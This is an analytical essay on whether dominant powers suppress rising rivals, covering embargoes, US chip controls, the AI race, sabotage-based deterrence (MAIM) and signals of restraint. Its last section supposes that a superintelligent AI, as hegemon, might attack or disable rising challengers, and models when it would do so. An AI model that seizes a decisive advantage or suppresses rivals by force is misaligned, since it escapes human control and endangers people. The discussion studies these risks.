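This record mostly supports Kennan's view that the causes of Soviet decline were internal. The embargo probably delayed Soviet military electronics by some years, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many. Containing Soviet influence gave the internal weaknesses time to take effect. Against a challenger without such weaknesses, the same policy might only have postponed the challenge.

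### The oil embargo on Japan

The American embargo on Japan is the main case in which denial hastened a war. By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years, and it bought roughly 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. Washington had restricted exports of aviation fuel and the best scrap iron in July 1940, then stopped all scrap iron exports that autumn. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, from which they could threaten British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japan's assets in the United States. He may have meant to keep selling Japan some oil, but officials never released the money to pay for it, so the sales stopped. Britain and the Dutch East Indies imposed their own restrictions.

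Japan had enough oil for about two years, or less if it went to war, and every month of negotiation used up more of it. The United States was also building a much larger navy, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly get worse without an operation, though the operation was dangerous. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil. Washington also wanted Japanese troops out of China, which the army would not accept, and on 7 December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

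Japan was already conquering its neighbours, and the embargo was a response to its latest advance. Without the embargo, Japan might have seized the Dutch oilfields later, with more fuel in reserve. It might also have attacked the Soviet Union, as some of its leaders wanted that summer. The historian Waldo Heinrichs argues in *Threshold of War* (1988) that Roosevelt was partly trying to prevent such an attack. The embargo therefore explains when the war began better than it explains why Japan and the United States were enemies.

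Japan's economy was about a fifth the size of America's, far from parity. Under power transition theory, a dominant power has little reason to fear an attack from a state that far behind, but denial can create that danger by convincing a weak state that it will only get weaker.

### Expectations of future trade

Dale Copeland built a general theory around this in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Liberals usually expect trade to prevent war because both sides profit from it, while realists expect dependence on foreign goods to make states insecure. Copeland argues that either can be right, depending on whether a dependent state expects trade to continue. If it does, it has good reason to keep the peace, but if it expects others to cut off its supplies, it also expects to decline and so has reason to fight sooner.

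Suppose continued trade is worth 10 to a dependent state, and war now would mean a loss of 5. An embargo would mean a loss of 20 if the state gave in to it. If the state could fight just as well after an embargo began, it would always wait, because the worst outcome of waiting would be the same war later. But suppose an embargo would drain its stocks, so that a later war would mean a loss of 18. If π is the chance that trade continues, waiting is better only if

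$$10\pi - 18(1-\pi) > -5, \quad\text{or}\quad \pi > \frac{13}{28} \approx 46\%$$

A state that puts the chance of continued trade at 40 per cent would therefore attack while the goods were still arriving. But if an embargo would mean a loss of only 4, the state would never choose war. This helps explain why CoCom did not provoke the Soviet Union the way the oil embargo provoked Japan. The Soviet Union had its own oil, coal and steel, and a war with the United States would have been far more destructive once both had nuclear weapons.

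In this theory, the dominant power also has a commitment problem. It could calm a dependent challenger by promising to keep trading, but the challenger can't be sure a later government will keep that promise. To be believed, the dominant power may have to sell goods that help the challenger grow.

Copeland tested the theory on about forty episodes between 1790 and 1991 and found that economic expectations mattered in most of them. But a government planning a war will also expect an embargo, and Germany's pessimism about trade was partly a result of its own intention to go to war. In a 1936 memorandum, Hitler ordered that the German army and economy be ready for war within four years, and much of the economic plan concerned substitutes for imports.

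### Powers whose rise is stalling

Michael Beckley argues in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023) that the most dangerous states are those whose rapid growth has begun to slow. That growth has given them large armed forces and high ambitions. When it falters, their leaders fear losing the chance to achieve those ambitions, so they repress dissent at home and push for markets and resources abroad. Beckley's examples include the United States after the slump of the 1890s and Japan between the world wars. In *Danger Zone* (2022), he and Hal Brands applied the argument to China.

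If Beckley is right, denial is most dangerous when it works, because it worsens a powerful challenger's prospects. But slowdowns are common, so a researcher can find one before many wars. Germany's economy was still growing strongly in the years before 1914, and its leaders were worried about Russia's growth. In 1898 the United States fought Spain, a much weaker power, so that case is poor evidence that a slowing challenger endangers a hegemon. Japan's long stagnation after 1990 did not lead to aggression, though Japan had American protection and access to foreign markets.

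Trouble at home can also make a government less confident about fighting. In IGCC's *The Shadow of the Thucydides Trap after China's Fifth Plenum* (2026), the political scientist James Lee discusses Xi's purge of senior officials that autumn, more than half of them senior military officers. Analysts concluded that the purge made a war over Taiwan less likely in the near term.

### Why dominant powers act late

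James Lee also draws a lesson about timing from Thucydides. He argues that Athens built up the means to keep its enemies out of the Aegean Sea, and that Sparta did nothing effective to stop it until those means were in place. Athens was then confident enough to refuse Sparta's demand that it lift the Megarian Decree, a trade ban on one of Sparta's allies. Lee advises the United States to invest in forces and alliances that can deter China. This would contain China's influence without necessarily slowing its growth.

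Duan's three explanations for why dominant powers fail to stop a challenger fit American policy towards China fairly well. China accommodated the United States while China was weak, so its later ambitions were hard to judge. The two countries also had a common enemy in the Soviet Union until 1991. The third explanation, neglect of secondary states, matters when a dominant power tries to deny goods to a challenger, because secondary states may make those goods. Advanced chip factories need Dutch and Japanese equipment, but the United States announced its most important chip controls before either country had agreed to join them.

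### American controls on advanced chips

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's access to advanced chips and the tools for making them. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) explains that the controls stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips in China. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) describes the controls' purpose as freezing China's advanced chip production and supercomputing.

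Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had explained the reasoning three weeks earlier in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the old "sliding scale" approach required the United States to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Much of his strategy concerned American strength, including $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research, but the export controls were plainly a form of denial. The aim also had no natural limit, because a government that wants the largest possible lead always has a reason to tighten the controls, even when it already has a safe margin against parity.

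There was a case for delaying the chip export controls. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) asks whether Washington squandered leverage it could have used later, and whether it should have spent more time winning over allies. An embargo is most effective before the target has prepared for it, but imposing one gives the target a reason to start preparing.

The policy has since changed direction several times.

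| Date | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20, a still slower replacement | Tighter |
| July–August 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
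| December 2025–January 2026 | Case-by-case approval for the much faster H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences required for large-scale remote access through foreign data centres | Tighter |

The January 2026 rule limited shipments to half the quantity sold to American customers and required independent testing, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes. In practice, President Trump had returned to something like the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected. Nvidia argued that shutting out American chipmakers would help their Chinese competitors. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, from three unnamed sources, that the head of BIS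 pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

Beijing then held up many of the chips itself to encourage Chinese companies to use domestic ones. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping chips of this generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter.

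The newest rule closes a large gap in the controls. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they appeared free to rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS (2026) announced the rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 H200s by Nvidia's published speeds.

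### How far behind China is

Estimates of China's lag in AI run from almost nothing to more than a year. The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January. Several of the strongest open models were Chinese. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, came out in April 2026 with a score that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten the previous November. China also has closed models, so the four-month lag does not measure a gap between countries.

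The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of leading open-weight models in July 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reports that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results, and it does not know whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April.

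Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely", and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts it at 2.7 per cent. These findings do not necessarily contradict Epoch, because a small difference in scores can still represent several months of work. Public tests may also make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

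None of these estimates isolates the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how far behind China would have been without them. The controls might account for four months of Epoch's seven-month gap if China would otherwise have trailed by three, but they had no effect that the index can detect if it would have trailed by seven anyway. American companies also had a head start and far more private investment, which would have given them an advantage under any export policy.

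Chinese developers have also had more access to American chips than the rules suggest. They bought chips before each restriction, rented others abroad and, according to American officials, used smuggled ones. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. A small gap could therefore mean either that denial does not work or that the United States has not yet denied China much access to chips.

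The controls may limit China's total computing power more than the quality of its best model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. It estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as many to train GPT-5, which was released five months earlier and scored slightly higher, though Epoch calls that figure speculative. Developers can partly make up for scarce chips with better methods or by learning from a competitor's published work. But a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of a model and fewer experiments, a disadvantage that a ranking of the best models doesn't measure.

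### Whether chip controls could provoke a war

Copeland's theory suggests comparing China's dependence on foreign chips with Japan's dependence on oil. China does depend on these chips, and Tencent's president said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. But unlike oil, which is burned once, chips can be used in a data centre for years, so a chip embargo does not force a government to decide within months. China can also make less advanced chips at home. By holding up the H200s, Beijing has shown that a state expecting an embargo can prepare for one without going to war.

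China can also retaliate economically, which Japan could hardly do in 1941. It had suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest controls, but also that Xi greeted Trump warmly in Shenzhen days later. Each government can hurt the other's industries, and so far both have preferred to bargain. That could change if China came to see the controls as part of an effort to end its growth, or if it thought it could get the chips it needs by seizing Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, though an invasion would probably wreck or isolate those factories.

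### Containment compared with war and accommodation

| Response | Delay to the challenger's growth | Cost to the dominant power | Risk of provoking war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive war | About 15–20 years after total defeat; from months to many years after a limited strike | Very high, and ruinous against a nuclear power | War is the policy |
| Denial | Unknown, but probably small for the Soviet economy; unknown for Chinese AI | Lost sales, retaliation and quarrels with allies | High for a dependent state with dwindling stocks, lower for a self-sufficient one |
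| Containing influence | Little or none | Decades of military spending, and sometimes wars elsewhere | Moderate, with dangerous crises |
| Accommodation | None, and it may speed growth | Concessions now and harder bargaining later | Low if the challenger's aims are limited, high if they are not |

Total war has the best record of delaying challengers, but no rational government would try it against a nuclear power. Denial requires much less of the dominant power, and even a short delay can be useful if the challenger is likely to stall anyway. Lebow and Valentino found that uneven growth has seldom produced a power transition, which suggests that many challengers do stall.

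How much risk of war a dominant power should accept for that delay depends on how destructive the war would be. Suppose that a war with a full-grown challenger would mean a loss of 100, and that its chance is 30 per cent if nobody interferes. Denial costs 3 and cuts the chance to 20 per cent, but it has a chance x of provoking a war now, while the challenger is weaker and the loss would be only 40. Denial is then better than doing nothing if

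$$3 + 40x + 20(1-x) < 30, \quad\text{or}\quad x < 35\%$$

If the challenger already has nuclear weapons, a war now would also mean a loss of about 100, and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 9 per cent. A dominant power in that position has good reason to restrict only the goods that matter most for military power and keep trading the rest, so that the challenger still has something to lose by fighting.

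## The race for superintelligence: would rivals attack the leader first?

A state that leads in AI can try to stay ahead by denying chips to its rivals. But if the rivals think the leader is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, they may want to stop it while it is still vulnerable. This reverses the usual case for suppression, in which the dominant state considers whether it must hold down its challengers.

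Organski's theory hardly allows for such a moment, because its main sources of power, population and productivity, change slowly. An August 2026 preprint on the American Political Science Association's server considers how AI alters these sources. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a country could turn money into labour by buying enough chips to run an AI workforce that rivals a skilled human one. Such a country might gain on others much faster than any industrializing country has.

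### Why rivals might attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* was written by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. It starts from the possibility that a state hands AI research over to AI systems. The state could run ten thousand copies of one capable system, each working about 100 times as fast as a human. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, the state would get a decade of AI development in a year. It might then find ways to track submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike, which would leave its rivals without a nuclear deterrent.

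The rivals would also be in danger if the leader lost control of its AI while developing it. They therefore have reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail, and the leader's good intentions would do little to reassure them. In Powell's model of preventive war, the rising state cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its later strength. But even a binding promise would not protect rivals from an AI that the leader no longer controlled.

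Hendrycks and colleagues list the rivals' options from least to most severe. A rival would begin by spying. It could then use hackers or insiders to quietly sabotage the training of a new system, as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The leader would struggle to protect itself. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Expelling every possible spy would also damage the project because, they say, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

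A leader that expects sabotage may decide not to pursue superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear powers from attacking each other. They think it already exists, but that governments need to maintain it by making clear which projects would provoke which response, putting data centres far from cities, and accepting inspections so that rivals don't attack data centres that only run chatbots. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar step to maintain deterrence in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

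*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against an American race to superintelligence, had made a similar forecast three months earlier. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would understand it too, and might risk a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would not answer with its full arsenal. The paper calls such an attack pre-emptive, but in the usual sense of the terms it would be preventive.

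Espionage does not remove the danger. If rivals can steal the leader's work, they keep up and the lead disappears, but if they cannot, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then the United States would not need to race them.
- It might hide the project, which is hard to do with huge data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity.
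- Its rivals might expect to win, but only in a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

These claims rest mostly on reasoning. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that fell behind regularly turned to military conflict, but the players were not risking their own cities. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not go ahead, even though China had no bomb to retaliate with.

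### Racing as a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman believe that both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two numbers, which would make holding back the better choice in every case and contradict their text.) Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each state will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will.

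How confident it must be depends on the value of racing alone. Let w be that value and p the chance that the other side holds back. A state does better to hold back if

$$10p > wp + (1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{11-w}$$

When w is 2, an 11 per cent chance is enough, but when w is 8, the state needs a 33 per cent chance. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice however much the state trusts its rival.

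Much of the argument about racing is about w, the value of winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe and would let Washington negotiate from strength. Katzke and Futerman set w low because the winner might have to fight a war, lose control of its AI, or lose its democracy to the few people commanding it. A credible threat of sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would lower w further and so could support an agreement that trust alone could not.

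A government that understands the danger might still race. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build. To change their minds, an agreement would have to cut the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent, or the threat of attack would have to raise the risk of building by more than ten percentage points.

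Scholars disagree about whether inspectors could verify such an agreement. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is badly suited to arms control. They say its military and civilian uses look alike and run through the whole economy, so inspectors would see too many of a country's secrets. Katzke and Futerman, who rely on earlier work by the same two scholars, think a superintelligence project would be an exception because it would need the largest data centres. They concede that this would change if developers could spread the training over many sites or needed far less computing power.

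### Why an attack might never come

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless. On this point they cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack in the AI race, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Burdette and three co-authors also published *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't* in 2025.

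This objection applies more to air strikes than to covert sabotage. Suppose a rival sees a 20 per cent chance of ending up at the leader's mercy and counts that outcome as a loss of 100, giving an expected loss of 20. If an air strike on the leader's data centres carried a 30 per cent chance of an equally ruinous war, its expected loss would be 30, so the rival would not order it even if it were certain to end the project. Covert sabotage with an expected loss of 2 would be worth trying if it cut the danger by more than two percentage points.

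The loss may also be smaller than rivals fear. In his chapter for the same collection, Fearon argues that AI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, according to the introduction to Kreps and colleagues. A state could never run a real-world test of a plan to destroy an enemy's whole arsenal at once. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep their controls off networks or find other ways to deliver them. A perfect missile defence would face the same obstacles. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, the rival faces harder bargaining rather than conquest, and it would still risk retaliation if it attacked. The argument is much less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons.

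Even if Fearon is right, a government could still attack because it disagrees with him. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether sabotage by cyberattack could stop a rival's programme. A developer that keeps copies of its work elsewhere can restart a damaged training run. The victim may also try again with more money and better secrecy, as Iraq did after the Osirak raid. If the attacker has to strike every few months, its costs rise and it is more likely to be caught.

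Deterrence also conflicts with secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but also recommend attacks that leave few traces. A developer that blames a sabotaged training run on faulty chips loses time but doesn't learn to fear its rival. A government could announce a general policy of sabotage while denying any particular act, though the leader might then blame it for accidents.

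Leaders of rival states would also have to recognize when to act. AI improves gradually, without an unmistakable event like a nuclear test, and outsiders measure it poorly. In 1949 American intelligence predicted that the first Soviet bomb would come about four years later than it did, even though analysts knew what to look for. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war but leaves them unprepared for an AI that escapes control.

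The political scientist Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the study of attacks on nuclear programmes, thinks a long period of ambiguity is the main danger. According to the introduction's account of her chapter, a faster and more open race might be safer because governments would soon share an understanding of what AI can do. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and states cut corners on safety. He also worries that a state that believed its deterrent was about to fail would feel it had to strike first. Kreps's proposal depends on openness, but it is hard to see why states in a fierce race would be open with each other.

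Rendall and colleagues, in the most recent assessment, do not rule out an attack. They note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and think a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They think the early stages of such self-improvement have arguably begun, because AI companies now rely so much on AI to write their software. Because of Taiwan's chip factories, a race could also make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

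However, they doubt that both countries are racing yet. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first, and they take the relaxation of American chip controls as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently either. They worry that American talk of a race could start one. On present evidence, espionage and deniable sabotage seem much more likely than an open attack, which would probably require both a clear breakthrough and a government convinced that it had no other way to survive.

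### Four ways to signal restraint

A leader that fears attack can defend its data centres or threaten to retaliate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether the United States could instead convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. The paper calls such a threat "trampling". Under this strategy, the United States could keep building powerful AI and would benefit from a lower risk of war.

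Such a promise is unusually hard to believe. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might mean little once AI had made it vastly richer and stronger. The people in charge may also be replaced or be changed by power, so even a sincere government cannot guarantee how the government that eventually holds the advantage will act. Patell and Guest examine whether four kinds of costly signal, as classified by the political scientist Kai Quek, could overcome these two problems.

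| Signal | When the state pays | Effect of its later conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that it would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | The expense of mobilizing troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, often repeatedly | None | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers the payment if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds |

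Sunk costs fail to reassure rivals because an aggressive state would pay them too. Suppose war now would lose the United States 20, and dominating its rivals would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. A rival will attack unless it sees the United States spend a certain amount. The restrained government will spend up to 20 to avoid war. The aggressive one will spend up to 70, because it also gains the chance to dominate. Any amount too large for the aggressive government is therefore too large for the restrained one as well. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the state owes them however it behaves.

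A penalty that falls only on a promise-breaker can deter trampling. If trampling means forfeiting m, the aggressive government would gain 50 − m from it, so it holds back once m is at least 50. Both kinds of government will make the promise, so the rival still cannot tell them apart, but it no longer needs to because neither would trample it. In Patell and Guest's model, the signal would reveal an aggressive government only if it would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused and the forfeit were at least 70.

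Breaking a public pledge probably carries a much smaller penalty. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country profits, and foreign governments can do little to a state that dominates them. Forfeitable assets impose a penalty whether or not anyone disapproves, which is why Patell and Guest count them among the more promising signals.

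The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party, which would keep or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But if the assets were due back on a fixed date, an aggressive US government could wait until it had them before breaking its word. AI chips avoid this problem because their owner can use them remotely, without ever getting them back. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and run them for as long as it liked, while the host stood ready to seize or destroy them.

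It is harder to decide how large the deposit should be. A sum large enough to restrain a country with superintelligence might be more than Congress would hand over today. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or including things that AI cannot make more of, such as prized historical artefacts. A state strong enough to overpower a nuclear power might also take its deposit back by force, although it would have to attack the host and the rival at once.

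### Making abuse of the lead impossible

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would leave the United States unable, or barely able, to trample anyone. For example, it could build only AI systems that lack the skills needed to do so, such as weapons design, or that refuse to use them no matter who gives the order. Rivals who were sure of such a guarantee would not need to guess at American intentions.

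Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. Rivals would also need proof that nobody had altered the systems they inspected, and that no others were running in a secret data centre. Even a system that never designed a weapon might make scientific discoveries that people could use to build one, or help build a successor without the same limits. Developers could try to make each generation pass on its limits to the next, but Patell and Guest warn that this would make mistakes harder to correct, and that someone could use the same method to lock in bad principles.

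Limits on weapons may be easier to check than limits on AI. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. But the owner would want to fool the mechanism by faking an attack, and the enemy would want to fool it by hiding one. A missile that disables itself when it enters a particular country's airspace is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. Still, rivals would be reassured only if such weapons made up most of the US arsenal and the United States could not secretly build others.

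A related device would automatically cut the power to military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. This forfeit would need no third party. A rough precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But a false alarm could be disastrous, and Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

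More modest steps are available now. AI companies write specifications for how their systems should behave, and these could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, though it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack with AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition. New rules for such weapons could also backfire by suggesting to rivals that the weapons are nearly ready.

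### How much reassurance rivals need

Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States wanted to trample it and would gain a decisive advantage. Actual governments would be less certain, since they may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that it would use it so brutally. In the model, a rival that would lose c in a war and V if trampled is better off attacking only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above c/V.

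If c is 20 and V is 100, that threshold is 20 per cent. Suppose a rival thinks it 70 per cent likely that a decisive advantage is possible, 70 per cent likely that the United States would then get it, and 50 per cent likely that it would then trample others. The combined chance is 24.5 per cent, so the rival attacks. If diplomacy and some forfeitable assets lower the third estimate to 40 per cent, the combined chance falls to 19.6 per cent and the rival holds back. If the rival were certain of the first two points, the same measures would have to lower the third estimate to 20 per cent.

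The threshold is much lower for attacks with a smaller expected loss. If covert sabotage would work at an expected loss of only 5, a 5 per cent chance of being trampled is enough to justify it. Reassurance that prevents a war may therefore not prevent sabotage. Rivals can also see a threat that does not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003, and vague promises from a secretive project would do little to correct that mistake.

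The reassurance may not have to last forever, because rivals may expect to catch up or find another source of strength. If they think this will take five years, the United States only has to convince them that it will keep its promise for that long. Keeping chips in another country for those five years could be enough, even if nobody would trust the arrangement to last a century.

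## Which findings carry over to a superintelligent hegemon

Suppose a state that relies on superintelligent AI, or the AI itself, has won the race and holds a decisive strategic advantage. It would almost certainly win a war against any rival, but it still has to decide what to do about anyone whose power grows later, such as a country filling new data centres with chips or a group training a second superintelligence.

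Nobody has observed a superintelligent hegemon, so any conclusion about its behaviour is an inference from theories about states. Those theories make assumptions about how much each side loses by fighting, how fast power shifts, what each side can know about the other and credibly promise, and how leaders think. Superintelligence could change all of these conditions, and not all of the changes would make suppression more likely.

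Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies Fearon's bargaining model to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. It leaves out far stronger systems. As the gap widens, conflict harms the stronger side less, and Goldstein thought strategic models of conflict do not apply to people who step on ant-hills. In his scenario humanity is the declining power and AI the rising one, whereas a superintelligent hegemon would already be dominant and have a position to lose. His work is therefore a better guide to a contest between the hegemon and a second AI than to how the hegemon would treat people who remain far behind.

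### Patience and small losses of security

In a new version of the earlier bargaining example, with the stake still worth 1 in every period, the hegemon has a 99 per cent chance of winning a war now, and the challenger's growth will cut that to 98 per cent from the next period on. War brings the hegemon a one-time loss of 2. As before, war is final, and after the shift the challenger leaves the hegemon only what the hegemon could get by fighting.

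Waiting has two benefits. The hegemon keeps all of today's stake instead of a 99 per cent chance of it, a gain of 0.01, and it puts off the losses from war by one period. But its share of everything afterwards falls by one percentage point. This decline matters more to a more patient hegemon, which has a higher discount factor.

| | Discount factor 0.9, odds fall to 98% | Discount factor 0.99, odds fall to 98% | Discount factor 0.99, odds stay at 99% |
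|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from waiting | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Loss from waiting | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Value of war now | 7.9 | 97 | 97 |
| Best available peace | 8.02 | 96.04 | 97.03 |
| Decision | Tolerate | Suppress | Tolerate |

The impatient hegemon lets the challenger grow, but the patient one attacks to prevent a shift of even one percentage point in the odds, because it expects to bear the loss for a very long time. If the odds do not change, even the patient hegemon has no preventive motive. It favors not attacking by a margin of only 0.03, but any benefit from the challenger's growth would add to that margin.

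In general, with p₀ as the hegemon's present chance of winning, c as its cost of war and δ as the discount factor, it attacks if its chance is about to fall by more than

$$\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left[1-p_0+c(1-\delta)\right]$$

That comes to about 2.3 percentage points for the impatient hegemon and 0.03 for the patient one.

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that the challenger will impose hard terms after the shift. That looks doubtful here, because a challenger with a 2 per cent chance of winning could not dictate terms. If it can instead keep only what it could get by fighting, and war costs it 2 as well, the patient hegemon tolerates growth until the challenger's chance of winning reaches about 5 per cent, and the impatient one until about 43 per cent. Patience still makes the hegemon far less tolerant, but even a patient hegemon no longer has to attack over every slight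 gain.

It is a guess that a superintelligence would be patient. It would not age or face elections, so it could expect to keep its position longer than any politician does, but its patience would depend on its goals. Even a short fixed term of office might not stop it from attacking a rising challenger. Under the hard terms, a hegemon with a discount factor of 0.99 that had to hand over power after only five periods would still attack, since war would be worth 2.85 to it and peace 2.84. Goertzel's 200-year limit for his AI Nanny would therefore do little to make it tolerate challengers in its early years.

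### When force is cheap

Expected losses in war have probably done more than anything else to deter preventive attacks. The United States held back during its nuclear monopoly, but it never had an easy and certain way to stop the Soviet bomb. A superintelligent hegemon might be able to disable a data centre without killing anyone, and no third power would be waiting to take advantage of its exhaustion.

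If the impatient hegemon lost only 0.1 by using force, instead of 2, suppression would be worth 9.8 to it and peace at most 9.73, so it would no longer tolerate the one-point loss. The less a hegemon loses by using force, the stronger its case for suppression when the challenger's growth threatens the hegemon's odds. But preventive war makes sense only when an advantage is about to disappear. If the hegemon could disable the same data centre just as easily next year, it would lose nothing by waiting to find out what people were using it for.

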